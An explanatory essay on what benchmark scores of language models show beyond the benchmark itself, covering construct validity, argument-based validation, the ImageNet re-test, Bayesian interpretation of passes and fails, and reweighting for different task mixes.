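# What a benchmark score shows about a language model beyond the benchmark

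## Benchmarks as stand-ins for abilities

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. People now use these models to write code, answer medical questions and do mathematics, and they want to know how good a given model is at each. Researchers mostly measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Someone runs the model on the tasks, scores its answers and publishes the result as a number.

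Few readers take a benchmark score as a fact about the benchmark's tasks alone. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general abilities, concluding, for instance, that a model has mathematical reasoning because it scored well on a set of mathematics problems. That conclusion is sometimes fair and sometimes badly wrong, and readers can't tell which from the score.

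Benchmarking began with hardware. According to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, buyers in the 1960s compared computers by running the same program on several machines. In the 1980s, with sponsorship from DARPA, the US military's research agency, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted the Common Task Framework, in which competitors used public training data and a referee scored their entries. These tasks were narrow and the tests closely resembled them, so a score on a speech-recognition test measured how well a system recognized speech. People now use benchmark scores to make much broader claims.

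### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from OpenAI, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers composed the problems, and 1,000 of them are reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

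Cobbe and colleagues print an example in which Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half of the people drink three sodas each, two people drink four each, and one drinks five. How many are left? The printed solution gives 11. The right answer is 14, because the guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, and whoever wrote the solution added an extra 3. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors that break them, so this kind of mistake is rare, but it is useful for showing how the parts of a benchmark fit together.

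Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K to illustrate those parts. The ability, which they call the phenomenon, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts a final answer as correct only if it equals the one in the key. The claim is whatever someone then says about the model. A model that reasoned faultlessly about Tina's sodas would answer 14, and exact match against that key would mark it wrong. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions also reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and exact match marks those correct.

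The score also depends on how the testers set things up. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because arithmetic slips were common. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 20.6 percent of the problems when they trained it to write out its working. A model of the same size trained to give the answer straight away solved 5.2 percent. Neither figure is obviously the right measure of the reasoning ability of a model that size.

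### Why anyone uses a proxy

Nobody can test a model on every problem that users might bring to it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as the reason for having benchmarks, which use a manageable set of examples instead. A benchmark is a proxy, which people measure because the ability they want to know about, the target capability, is hard to measure directly. The benchmark covers at most a part of that capability. Kearns notes that users care little about any particular mathematics benchmark and a good deal about whether the model can file their taxes or teach their children.

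Suppose a model gets 900 of the 1,000 GSM8K test problems right. The safest claim is that it got those 900 right and missed the other 100. A stronger claim is that the model would get about 90 percent right on new problems of the same sort, written by similar people following the same instructions. A still stronger claim is that the model is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning wherever it comes up. People move from the score to the general ability without noticing that they have made two inferences, each of which needs its own support.

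The claim about general ability covers out-of-distribution tasks, meaning tasks of a kind or in a mix that the benchmark's makers did not draw on. Geometry proofs and tax returns are both out-of-distribution relative to GSM8K. Machine-learning researchers also use the term relative to a model's training data, though Nguyen notes that no robust general account exists of what counts as outside that data's distribution. A task can be out-of-distribution in the first sense but not the second, since a model may have seen thousands of tax returns in training.

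### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both contributed to the committee's main innovation, explained it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Some tests are easy to check. An employer who doesn't care about block manipulation itself can give workers a block test, wait, and see whether the scores correlate with an outcome she does care about. This outcome, which she measures independently of the test, is called a criterion. When a teacher draws a spelling test from a list of words that pupils have to know, the items themselves matter, so she checks whether she sampled the list properly. Neither check works for an anxiety test, because no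 single outcome or list of items captures anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl reserved the term *construct validity* for such cases, where the tester wants to measure an attribute (a "construct") that nothing observable fully defines.

Their worked example starts with a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. To test these explanations, the investigator collects more evidence. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational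 aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

All this work makes it possible to predict behavior in new situations. A counselor has to forecast behavior in circumstances where nobody knows the correlation with X, and can do so only from a general idea of anxiety. Someone choosing a language model is usually in the same position, because no one has checked whether the benchmark score predicts performance on the job they need done.

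The construct validity of a benchmark score is the degree to which the score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. It has to be judged separately for each claim based on the score. "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." A GSM8K score, for example, can be good evidence about a model's ability to solve school word problems but weak evidence about its logical reasoning.

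They also advised that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports such a failure, in which models with strong results on established tests of language and reasoning struggled with tasks in invented languages. One of the results it cites is 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of completing commonsense sentences. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that at least some of the established benchmarks lack construct validity. That may be right, but the invented-language tasks could also require an additional ability that the older scores gave no reason to expect, such as keeping a set of unfamiliar rules in mind.

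Disputes like this are hard to settle when nobody has defined the ability. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels: the background concept (a loose idea such as "reasoning"), the systematized concept (an explicit definition of it), the measuring instruments, and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. Without the definition, nobody can tell whether a given problem belongs in the test.

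### Whether a dataset can stand for a general ability

Raji and colleagues go further and argue that no dataset can measure general ability. They illustrate this with a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are a jumble, including a Carrot Room and one for "Things You Find On a Wall", and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

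The argument is partly about size. Any dataset is finite and comes from a particular time and place, so it can no more contain "language understanding" than the museum can contain the world, and making it larger will not fix that. The argument is also about how the contents are chosen. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a well-known collection of English-language tasks. Its makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then eliminated some, largely for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. The makers of ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, took their categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database built by others for other purposes. About 45 percent of the images in ImageNet's 2011 version came from the United States, and roughly 1 percent each from China and India. Still, when a Microsoft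 model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's eight-task successor, in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

A test can be informative without covering everything, just as a doctor can learn a lot from a few milliliters of blood. A measure also doesn't have to resemble what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. A column of mercury does not look like heat, but people first trusted it because it roughly agreed with what their hands felt. Later they trusted it over their hands because it gave more regular results and physicists could explain why it worked. Kearns adds that nobody has to rely on a single benchmark. Many flawed measurements of mathematical reasoning should together give a better estimate than any one of them, although averaging removes only the errors that differ between benchmarks. If every mathematics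 benchmark consists of short, tidy problems with one right answer, their average still reflects performance only on problems of that kind.

The reply answers the argument from size, since every measurement is finite, but it is much weaker against the argument from selection. A few milliliters of blood are enough because blood is well mixed, but mathematics problems are not mixed in that way, so it matters who picked them and how. A sample supports conclusions about the population it was drawn from, and nobody has listed the population for "language understanding in general". Benchmarks could still be validated as thermometers were, through years of checking against other evidence. Raji and colleagues themselves do not object to benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks".

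### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues studied how much of this checking benchmark makers do. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a small language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each paper, one reviewer answered a long questionnaire. A second reviewer independently did the same for 46 papers chosen at random, and the two agreed 68 percent of the time on average across all questions.

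| What the reviewers found | Share of papers | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% | 54% |
| Uses a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition | 49% |
| Samples items by convenience | 12.3% entirely, another 27.0% in part | 38% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 32% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% | none given |
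| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Whether a paper defines the ability it tests is a yes-or-no question, so two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. The reviewers agreed 54 percent of the time. Bean and colleagues correct for chance with a statistic that runs from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1, and for this question it is 0.07. The 78.2 percent is therefore little more than one reader's impression, and the figures for real-world tasks and convenience sampling are also rough. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

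Fewer papers compare their results with a more realistic setting than the 31.2 percent that Bean and colleagues state. Their own counts show only 23 cases in which somebody had made such a comparison, and 119 in which the reviewer judged the benchmark itself to be realistic.

Convenience sampling means using whatever items are readily available, and its problems can go unnoticed. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a benchmark that reuses the questions has easy arithmetic too. High scores on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Nguyen argues that a strong score can indicate wider generalization only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned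 the concepts the benchmark is about. A model could meet both conditions on AIME questions and still do poorly on problems with larger numbers.

Benchmark makers rarely claim more than their own definitions cover. The reviewers recorded 435 cases in which the claims fitted the scope of the paper's definition and 18 in which they did not, and two reviewers agreed on this question 93 percent of the time. But claims easily fit a loose definition, and people who later quote a score may not have read the definition. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they ask for more clarity where readers stretch "math problems" into "logical reasoning".

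## Stating the claim and splitting it into steps

We can judge whether a score supports a claim only if the claim is worded so that some possible result would contradict it. The claim that a model is "good at math" is hard to disprove, because someone defending it can say they meant arithmetic if the model fails at geometry, and can blame the prompt if it fails at arithmetic.

A checkable claim must specify the system, the tasks and the conditions. For a language model, the system includes the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts the model is given during a test. OpenAI's first GSM8K models had a calculator, so a claim based on their scores should mention it. The claim must also make clear whether it concerns level (how well the model does in absolute terms) or rank (how it compares with other models), because a claim about one can be true while a claim about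 the other is false. An example of a claim about level is "Model A, with a calculator and one attempt per problem, will solve at least 85 percent of new problems that follow GSM8K's instructions", while a claim about rank would be "Model A will solve more of them than model B."

### Validating claims rather than tests

Cronbach and Meehl held that one validates a principle for making inferences, and Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns that idea into a procedure. In this argument-based approach, the investigator writes out every inference between the test answers and the final conclusion, with the assumptions behind each one, and then asks whether the chain is complete and the assumptions are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, though Kane notes that they also tend to be more useful.

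He separates interpreting a score from using it. A hospital might have good evidence that a model's score reflects medical knowledge and still be wrong to let the model triage patients. If the hospital drops the triage plan, its interpretation of the score may still be correct.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that validity is a property of the test. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer clearly meets both conditions, because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. They criticize the prevailing theory for focusing on meaning and correlation instead of on what exists and what causes what.

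The two accounts can disagree. Suppose models with high GSM8K scores also do better tax returns, but only because rich developers buy more math and tax training data. On Kane's account, the claim that higher GSM8K scores go with better tax returns can be well supported, but on Borsboom's, GSM8K does not measure tax skill, because tax skill does not produce the scores. The disagreement starts to matter when a developer buys only the math data, since its model may then score higher on GSM8K without doing better tax returns.

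Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the accounts as complementary, because Borsboom's explains what validity is and Kane's explains how to establish it. Kane's is easier to apply to a given score. Borsboom's first condition is a problem for language models, since nobody has shown that a model contains anything unified enough to call "reasoning", let alone that it causes the scores. It is still worth asking what does cause them, because a correlation without a known cause may not last.

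### Five inferences and their conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's procedure to machine learning. They write its logic as M ∧ A → I, where the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. Most of the work is finding out whether A is true. They break ambitious claims down into five kinds of inference.

Generalization takes us from the score on the tested items to the expected score on new items of the same kind. If the benchmark has n items, the observed error of a model f is

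R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ the answer in the key, and ℓ the penalty for the difference between the key and the model's answer. With exact match the penalty is 0 or 1, so 100 wrong answers out of 1,000 give an error of 0.10. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population of questions that the test items came from. For a language model, f has to stand for the model and its harness together, since changing either one can change the answers.

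Extrapolation applies the expected score to other benchmarks. Conceptualization goes from a group of benchmarks to the task people had in mind, such as "solving math problems". A predictability inference treats the best score any model has reached as the best possible. A decision inference turns performance into a rule for action, such as adopting any model that scores above 90 percent in a clinic.

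Each inference has its own conditions, which the last column restates for a language model.

| Inference | Condition | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The test data are independent of the model | The training data contain no test items or close copies, and nobody tuned the model or prompt on them |
| | The items are independent draws from one population | The questions are a random sample of the kind that the claim names, and not twenty variants of one template |
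| | There are enough items | Another sample of questions would give nearly the same score |
| Extrapolation | Performance is stable across related problems and data | The model does about as well on the other question sets, wordings and harnesses that the claim covers |
| | A score on one metric is informative about others | Exact-match scores indicate how an expert would grade the full solutions |
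| Conceptualization | The problem as posed captures the task | Short questions with one right answer involve what matters in the task |
| | The data represent the task's classes | The questions include every main type that the claim covers |
| | The metric reflects performance | Higher-scoring answers are ones that a competent person would also prefer |
| Predictability | The models are diverse and the data plentiful | Testers tried many kinds of model, with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts |
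| | The data include the relevant features | The prompt contains the information that the answer depends on |
| Decision | The rule reflects costs and benefits | The pass mark allows for the harm that a wrong answer does |
| | The rule is fair across subgroups | The model serves people who write in different languages about equally well |
| | The rule has no harmful wider effects | Relying on the score does not lead staff to stop checking the model's work |

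These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For example, a generalization inference can still be valid after some reuse of the test data, though it may require a larger test to reach the same confidence.

The first extrapolation condition, that performance is stable across other benchmarks, nearly restates the conclusion that a score carries over to them. In practice, someone tests the model on a few alternatives and assumes that the untested ones are similar. This assumption is the part of the claim most likely to be wrong.

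Abilities such as legal reasoning are harder still. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow two more conditions from Kane for these. There must be a plausible theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test items must represent the behavior that the theory ties to the ability. Psychologists have spent decades trying to meet such conditions for human abilities, and nobody knows how far their theories apply to language models.

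The predictability inference can look safer than it is. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict how American teenagers would be doing at age 15, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These low scores don't show that the outcomes are unpredictable, because the survey recorded 12,942 features for a fairly small number of families and missed influences that later interviews found, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. People make the same inference when they conclude that no model could do a task because current language models fail at it.

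Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend checking a claim by defining the inference, listing its conditions, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the claim to fit the evidence. The narrower claim then goes through the same steps. Following Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge. One broken span can make the bridge useless even if the others are sound, so it makes sense to check the weakest inference first.

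### The ImageNet re-test

Their main example is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. Between 2010 and 2015, the reported error rate in its competition fell from 28.2 to 3.57 percent, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. That conclusion assumes that the improvement carries over to new images of the same kind (generalization), to other image benchmarks (extrapolation), and to image classification as a whole (conceptualization).

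Researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test images for years, so it was unclear whether the models would do as well on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new test set with the original procedure. They collected photos uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected the images that showed a given object. The share of workers who selected an image, called its selection frequency, roughly indicates how easily people recognize the object. The grids also included some original ImageNet images, and the researchers matched those images' selection frequencies when they drew ten new images for each of the 1,000 classes.

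Accuracy on the new set was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the order of the models hardly changed.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
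| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Chance cannot explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point either way. Tuning to the old test images doesn't explain it well either. The newest models had the most opportunity to benefit from tuning, so they should have lost the most. Instead, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change this pattern.

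They suspected that the new images were slightly harder, so they drew two more sets from the same pool to test this. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73. It fell by 3.2 points on a set averaging 0.85 and rose by 2.1 on one averaging 0.93. All three sets contained correctly labeled photos of the same classes, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. That is roughly the whole spread among the convolutional networks (a standard design for image recognition) developed after AlexNet, the 2012 model that made the design famous.

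Most of the original drop seems to have come from an error in the matching. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain the error with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, any fair coins that land heads every time will match the rigged coins' record, but on later flips they will land heads only about half the time. Similarly, most Flickr candidates were less clear than ImageNet's images, so when a small group of workers gave a candidate a high selection frequency, it was probably partly due to luck.

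Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgments for each image. The original images now averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7 percent, although earlier figures had put the new set slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias in those earlier figures, they could explain all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop.

The correction makes the generalization inference more plausible, since it suggests that models lose only a few points on new images as clear as the old ones. It still doesn't justify claims about how high a model will score on other images, because a difference in clarity too small for careful researchers to notice lowered the models' scores by about eight points.

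### Why the ranking survived

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Give each classifier j a skill s_j and each image a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

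Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

With σ = 1, two classifiers with skills of 1.4 and 0.7 score 84 and 69 percent at an average difficulty of 0. When the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 74 and 56 percent. Both scores fall by at least ten points, but the better classifier stays ahead and loses fewer points.

This works because everyone finds the same items hard. If two systems find different items hard, a change in the mix of items can widen the gap between them or reverse their order. People and image classifiers appear to differ in this way. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, compared five trained people with a range of models. On the 590 classes that are objects, human accuracy was 4 percent higher than the best model's on the original set and 11 percent higher on the rebuilt one, so a claim that machines were nearly as accurate as people would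 have depended on the set used. Language models can also differ in what they find hard, because their training data differ, so their rankings may not hold when the questions change.

Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests that image models' rankings carry over. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 comparison by Kornblith, Shlens and Le, in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. They also cite work on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet, on which six well-known learning methods showed gains similar to those on ImageNet. But in both studies the researchers retrained the models on the new data. The results are therefore good evidence that a method that does better on ImageNet also does better elsewhere, but weaker evidence about a finished model used as it is, which is how people usually use language models.

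Conceptualization also has problems. About 20 percent of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, but the answer key lists only one. To compensate, the competition counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses. For a photo labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A model that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting on a street. The benchmark's makers also added 90 dog breeds to make it harder, so it rewards telling breeds apart, a skill that few other image tasks require.

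Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim that ImageNet error rates reflect error rates on image classification generally. They keep the claim that models with higher ImageNet scores tend to do better on other image-classification benchmarks, which is enough to track progress in the field.

But a claim about rank is not always the safer one. The top two models in the re-test had the same new accuracy to one decimal place, so the re-test doesn't show which is better. In the Fragile Families Challenge, resampling the evaluation data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. A company choosing between two models may need only their order, but to decide whether to let a model work unsupervised, it needs to know how often the model will be wrong.

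### Claims about outcomes and claims about abilities

A precise claim can still be about something that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about a criterion, meaning anything directly measurable, from claims about a construct, such as reasoning. They imagine a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim that it will also answer textbook questions on linear algebra correctly, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They find the first claim much easier to defend. It still needs testing, because the olympiad is a contest for school pupils and does not presuppose a university course in linear algebra, but trying the system on the textbook questions would settle it.

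Their longer example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is that a model answers questions like these accurately, the score directly measures what is claimed. The claim then mainly requires that the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in the settings where people will rely on it.

To claim that the model would do well on doctoral qualifying exams, one needs evidence that GPQA scores predict exam scores. Salaudeen and colleagues find no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim about medical diagnosis is further from what GPQA tests, since diagnosis may depend on a different kind of reasoning. Supporting that claim would require either a direct comparison between GPQA scores and diagnostic accuracy or an account of how scientific and medical reasoning are related.

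The claim that the model has general reasoning ability needs the most support. GPQA scores should agree with other measures of reasoning, and they should not merely reflect how many facts a model has memorized. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the GPQA paper establishes neither. The paper does compare experts with non-experts who could search the web, which partly tests whether looking up facts is enough to answer the questions, but the non-experts had limited time.

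Users of a benchmark can often avoid the argument about reasoning. If GPQA scores predicted diagnostic accuracy, a hospital could use them without settling what they measure, as the employer Cronbach and Meehl describe used the block test. It could do so only for patients and models like those for which scores and accuracy had been compared.

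## What passing or failing a proxy can imply

A hospital that has never compared GPQA scores with diagnostic accuracy can still learn something from a pass or a fail if it knows how the abilities the test requires relate to those diagnosis requires. A model that passes a test must have the target capability if the test requires everything the capability requires. A model that fails can't have the capability if the capability requires everything the test requires.

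### Necessary, sufficient and correlated proxies

Suppose an accountant gives a model the receipts, letters and old forms of 200 randomly chosen households and checks every tax return it prepares. This test is a sufficient proxy because passing it is enough to show that the model can do everything required to prepare returns for households like these. A subtraction test is a necessary proxy. Preparing a tax return requires subtracting deductions from income, so a model that can't subtract can't do the job, though passing the test doesn't show that it knows any tax law.

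Passing a proxy test isn't necessary for the target task if something could do the task and still fail the test. A model with a calculator could prepare tax returns despite being bad at mental subtraction, so failing a mental subtraction test rules out tax returns only if the model won't have a calculator. A test can also require something that the target task doesn't, such as an odd answer format. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the psychologists' term *construct irrelevance* for such influences. A model that fails such a test may have the ability and have failed only because of the format.

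*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* counts the models' failures with invented languages against them because it treats abstraction guided by meaning as a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning. Even if that is right, some of the failures could be due to features of the test unrelated to that kind of abstraction (construct irrelevance).

A proxy is not sufficient if something could pass the test and still fail at the target task. This can happen because the test omits part of the target, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call *construct underrepresentation*. Bean and colleagues list the opposite quality, *content validity*, which a test has when its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. A model can also pass by using a shortcut, a method that gets test items right but does not work on the target tasks.

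Making a test harder does not make passing it sufficient evidence of a broader ability. Olympiad problems are very hard, but they don't test linear algebra. People easily overlook this because they are used to judging other people. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that readers understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and infer that the model has related abilities too. A student who wins olympiad medals can almost certainly follow written instructions and add up a bill. We can infer this because we have long experience of which human abilities go together, but nobody has comparable experience with language models.

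Passing most benchmarks is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the capabilities people associate with them. An excellent diagnostician might fail GPQA's physics questions, and a model could answer every GPQA question without being able to work out what to ask a patient. Models that do better on GPQA may still tend to be better at diagnosis, since larger models trained on more data are often better at both. GPQA would then be a correlated proxy. A pass would make diagnostic skill more likely and a fail would make it less likely, but neither would be conclusive.

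### Passes and fails as probabilities

Few tests meet either condition exactly. Capable models sometimes fail and incapable ones sometimes pass, so it helps to ask how much a result should change the probability that a model has the target capability.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 have the capability. Capable models pass the test 95 percent of the time and incapable ones 40 percent of the time, so 285 capable models and 280 incapable ones pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a given model is capable from 30 percent to about 50 percent (285 of 565). A fail lowers it to about 3 percent, because only 15 of the 435 models that fail are capable.

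The general formula is Bayes' rule. If C means that the model has the capability,

P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) P(C) / [P(pass | C) P(C) + P(pass | not C) P(not C)]

The calculation for a fail is the same, with the chances of failing in place of the chances of passing.

In this example, a fail is much more informative than a pass. Capable models rarely fail, so a fail is strong evidence that the model is incapable. But so many incapable models pass that a model that passes is about equally likely to be capable or incapable. If the testers remove the shortcuts and only 5 percent of incapable models now pass, those models account for 35 of the 320 passes, and a pass raises the probability that a model is capable to about 89 percent.

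The table adds three invented tests for comparison, all starting from a probability of 30 percent.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| The example with shortcuts closed | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |
| Strictly necessary proxy | 100% | 40% | 52% | 0% |
| Strictly sufficient proxy | 60% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
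| Weakly correlated proxy | 70% | 40% | 43% | 18% |

Passing a strictly necessary test can be weak evidence of a capability. For the test in the table, a fail rules the capability out, but a pass only raises its probability from 30 to 52 percent. Closing shortcuts makes a pass stronger evidence because fewer incapable models pass, and it hardly changes what a fail means.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who gave the model a 5 percent chance of being capable should raise it to only 11 percent after a pass on the original test, while someone who began at 70 percent should raise it to 85. Two people can therefore agree on the score and the pass rates but disagree about whether the model is probably capable.

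The pass rates are usually the hardest numbers to get. To measure them, testers need one group of models they already know to be capable and another they know to be incapable, and for an ability like medical diagnosis they may have neither. Most people who use a benchmark guess these rates, often without realizing it. They can at least try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

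A benchmark usually produces a percentage, so someone has to choose the pass mark. If the mark is raised, fewer models that lack the capability pass, but more models that have it fail. A pass then generally becomes stronger evidence that a model has the capability, and a fail becomes weaker evidence that it doesn't. A tester who wants to draw both conclusions from one benchmark may therefore need two marks, a low one for ruling the capability out and a high one for ruling it in.

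### When the target has a different mix of tasks

A capability such as preparing tax returns covers many kinds of task, and a model can be good at some and bad at others. In that case it makes more sense to estimate how often the model will succeed than to ask whether it is capable. If we know its success rate on each type of task, we can calculate its success rate on any mix of those types:

target performance = Σ (share of type *k* in the target × success rate on type *k*)

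Suppose a model gets 95 percent of easy items right and 30 percent of hard ones. On a benchmark with 90 percent easy items and 10 percent hard ones, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5 percent. If the target task has 40 percent easy items and 60 percent hard ones, the same model succeeds 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 30 = 56 percent of the time. The difference comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard items, since the model is the same and no test items leaked into its training data.

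A change in the mix of easy and hard items can also reverse a ranking. A competing model that gets 90 percent of easy items and 50 percent of hard ones scores 86 percent on the benchmark, behind the first model. On the target it succeeds 66 percent of the time and leads by ten points. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested kept their order when the images got harder, but the ranking may change when models have different strengths.

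The formula requires a success rate for each type, so a single overall score isn't enough. It also assumes the model does as well on hard items in the target as on hard items in the benchmark, which is doubtful if "hard" means long multiplication in one and ambiguous instructions in the other. Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a mathematical guarantee for this method that relies on a similar assumption, namely that a given input has the same probability of each answer in both settings.

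Reweighting cannot correct for tasks that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 20 percent of the target is a kind of task missing from the benchmark, and the other 80 percent matches the benchmark exactly. If the model scores 88.5 percent on the benchmark, the tested part contributes 0.8 × 88.5 = 70.8 points. The untested part contributes nothing if the model always fails there and 20 points if it always succeeds. The score therefore shows only that target performance is between 70.8 and 90.8 percent.

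That range is 20 points wide because 20 percent of the target is untested. Adding more items of the same kinds to the benchmark would not narrow it. Anyone who quotes 88.5 percent as the model's performance on the whole target assumes that the model does equally well on the untested tasks. A more cautious person might assume that it gets between 50 and 80 percent of them right, which gives a range of 80.8 to 86.8 percent for the whole target. This range is narrower only because of that assumption, and the benchmark contains no evidence for it. Testing the model on even a few of the missing tasks would provide some.

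### A general bound

Researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees about what happens when tasks change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take the case of a spam filter that has learned from the email of one group of users, the source, and has to work for a new user, the target. Their result covers yes-or-no classifiers such as spam filters. It gives an upper limit on the filter's error on the target, made up of its error on the source, a measure of how different the two sets of emails are, and the combined error of the best single filter for both. In symbols,

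ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where *h* is the filter, ε_S and ε_T are its error rates on the source and the target, *d* is the difference between the two sets of emails, and λ is the combined error of the best single filter. The full version adds an allowance for measuring the difference from a limited number of emails.

The difference measure, *d*, depends on which filters the researchers allow. For every pair of allowed filters, they compare how often the two disagree on the source emails with how often they disagree on the target emails. The largest gap between these rates is ½*d*. The researchers can estimate *d* from unsorted source and target emails because they don't need to know which ones are spam.

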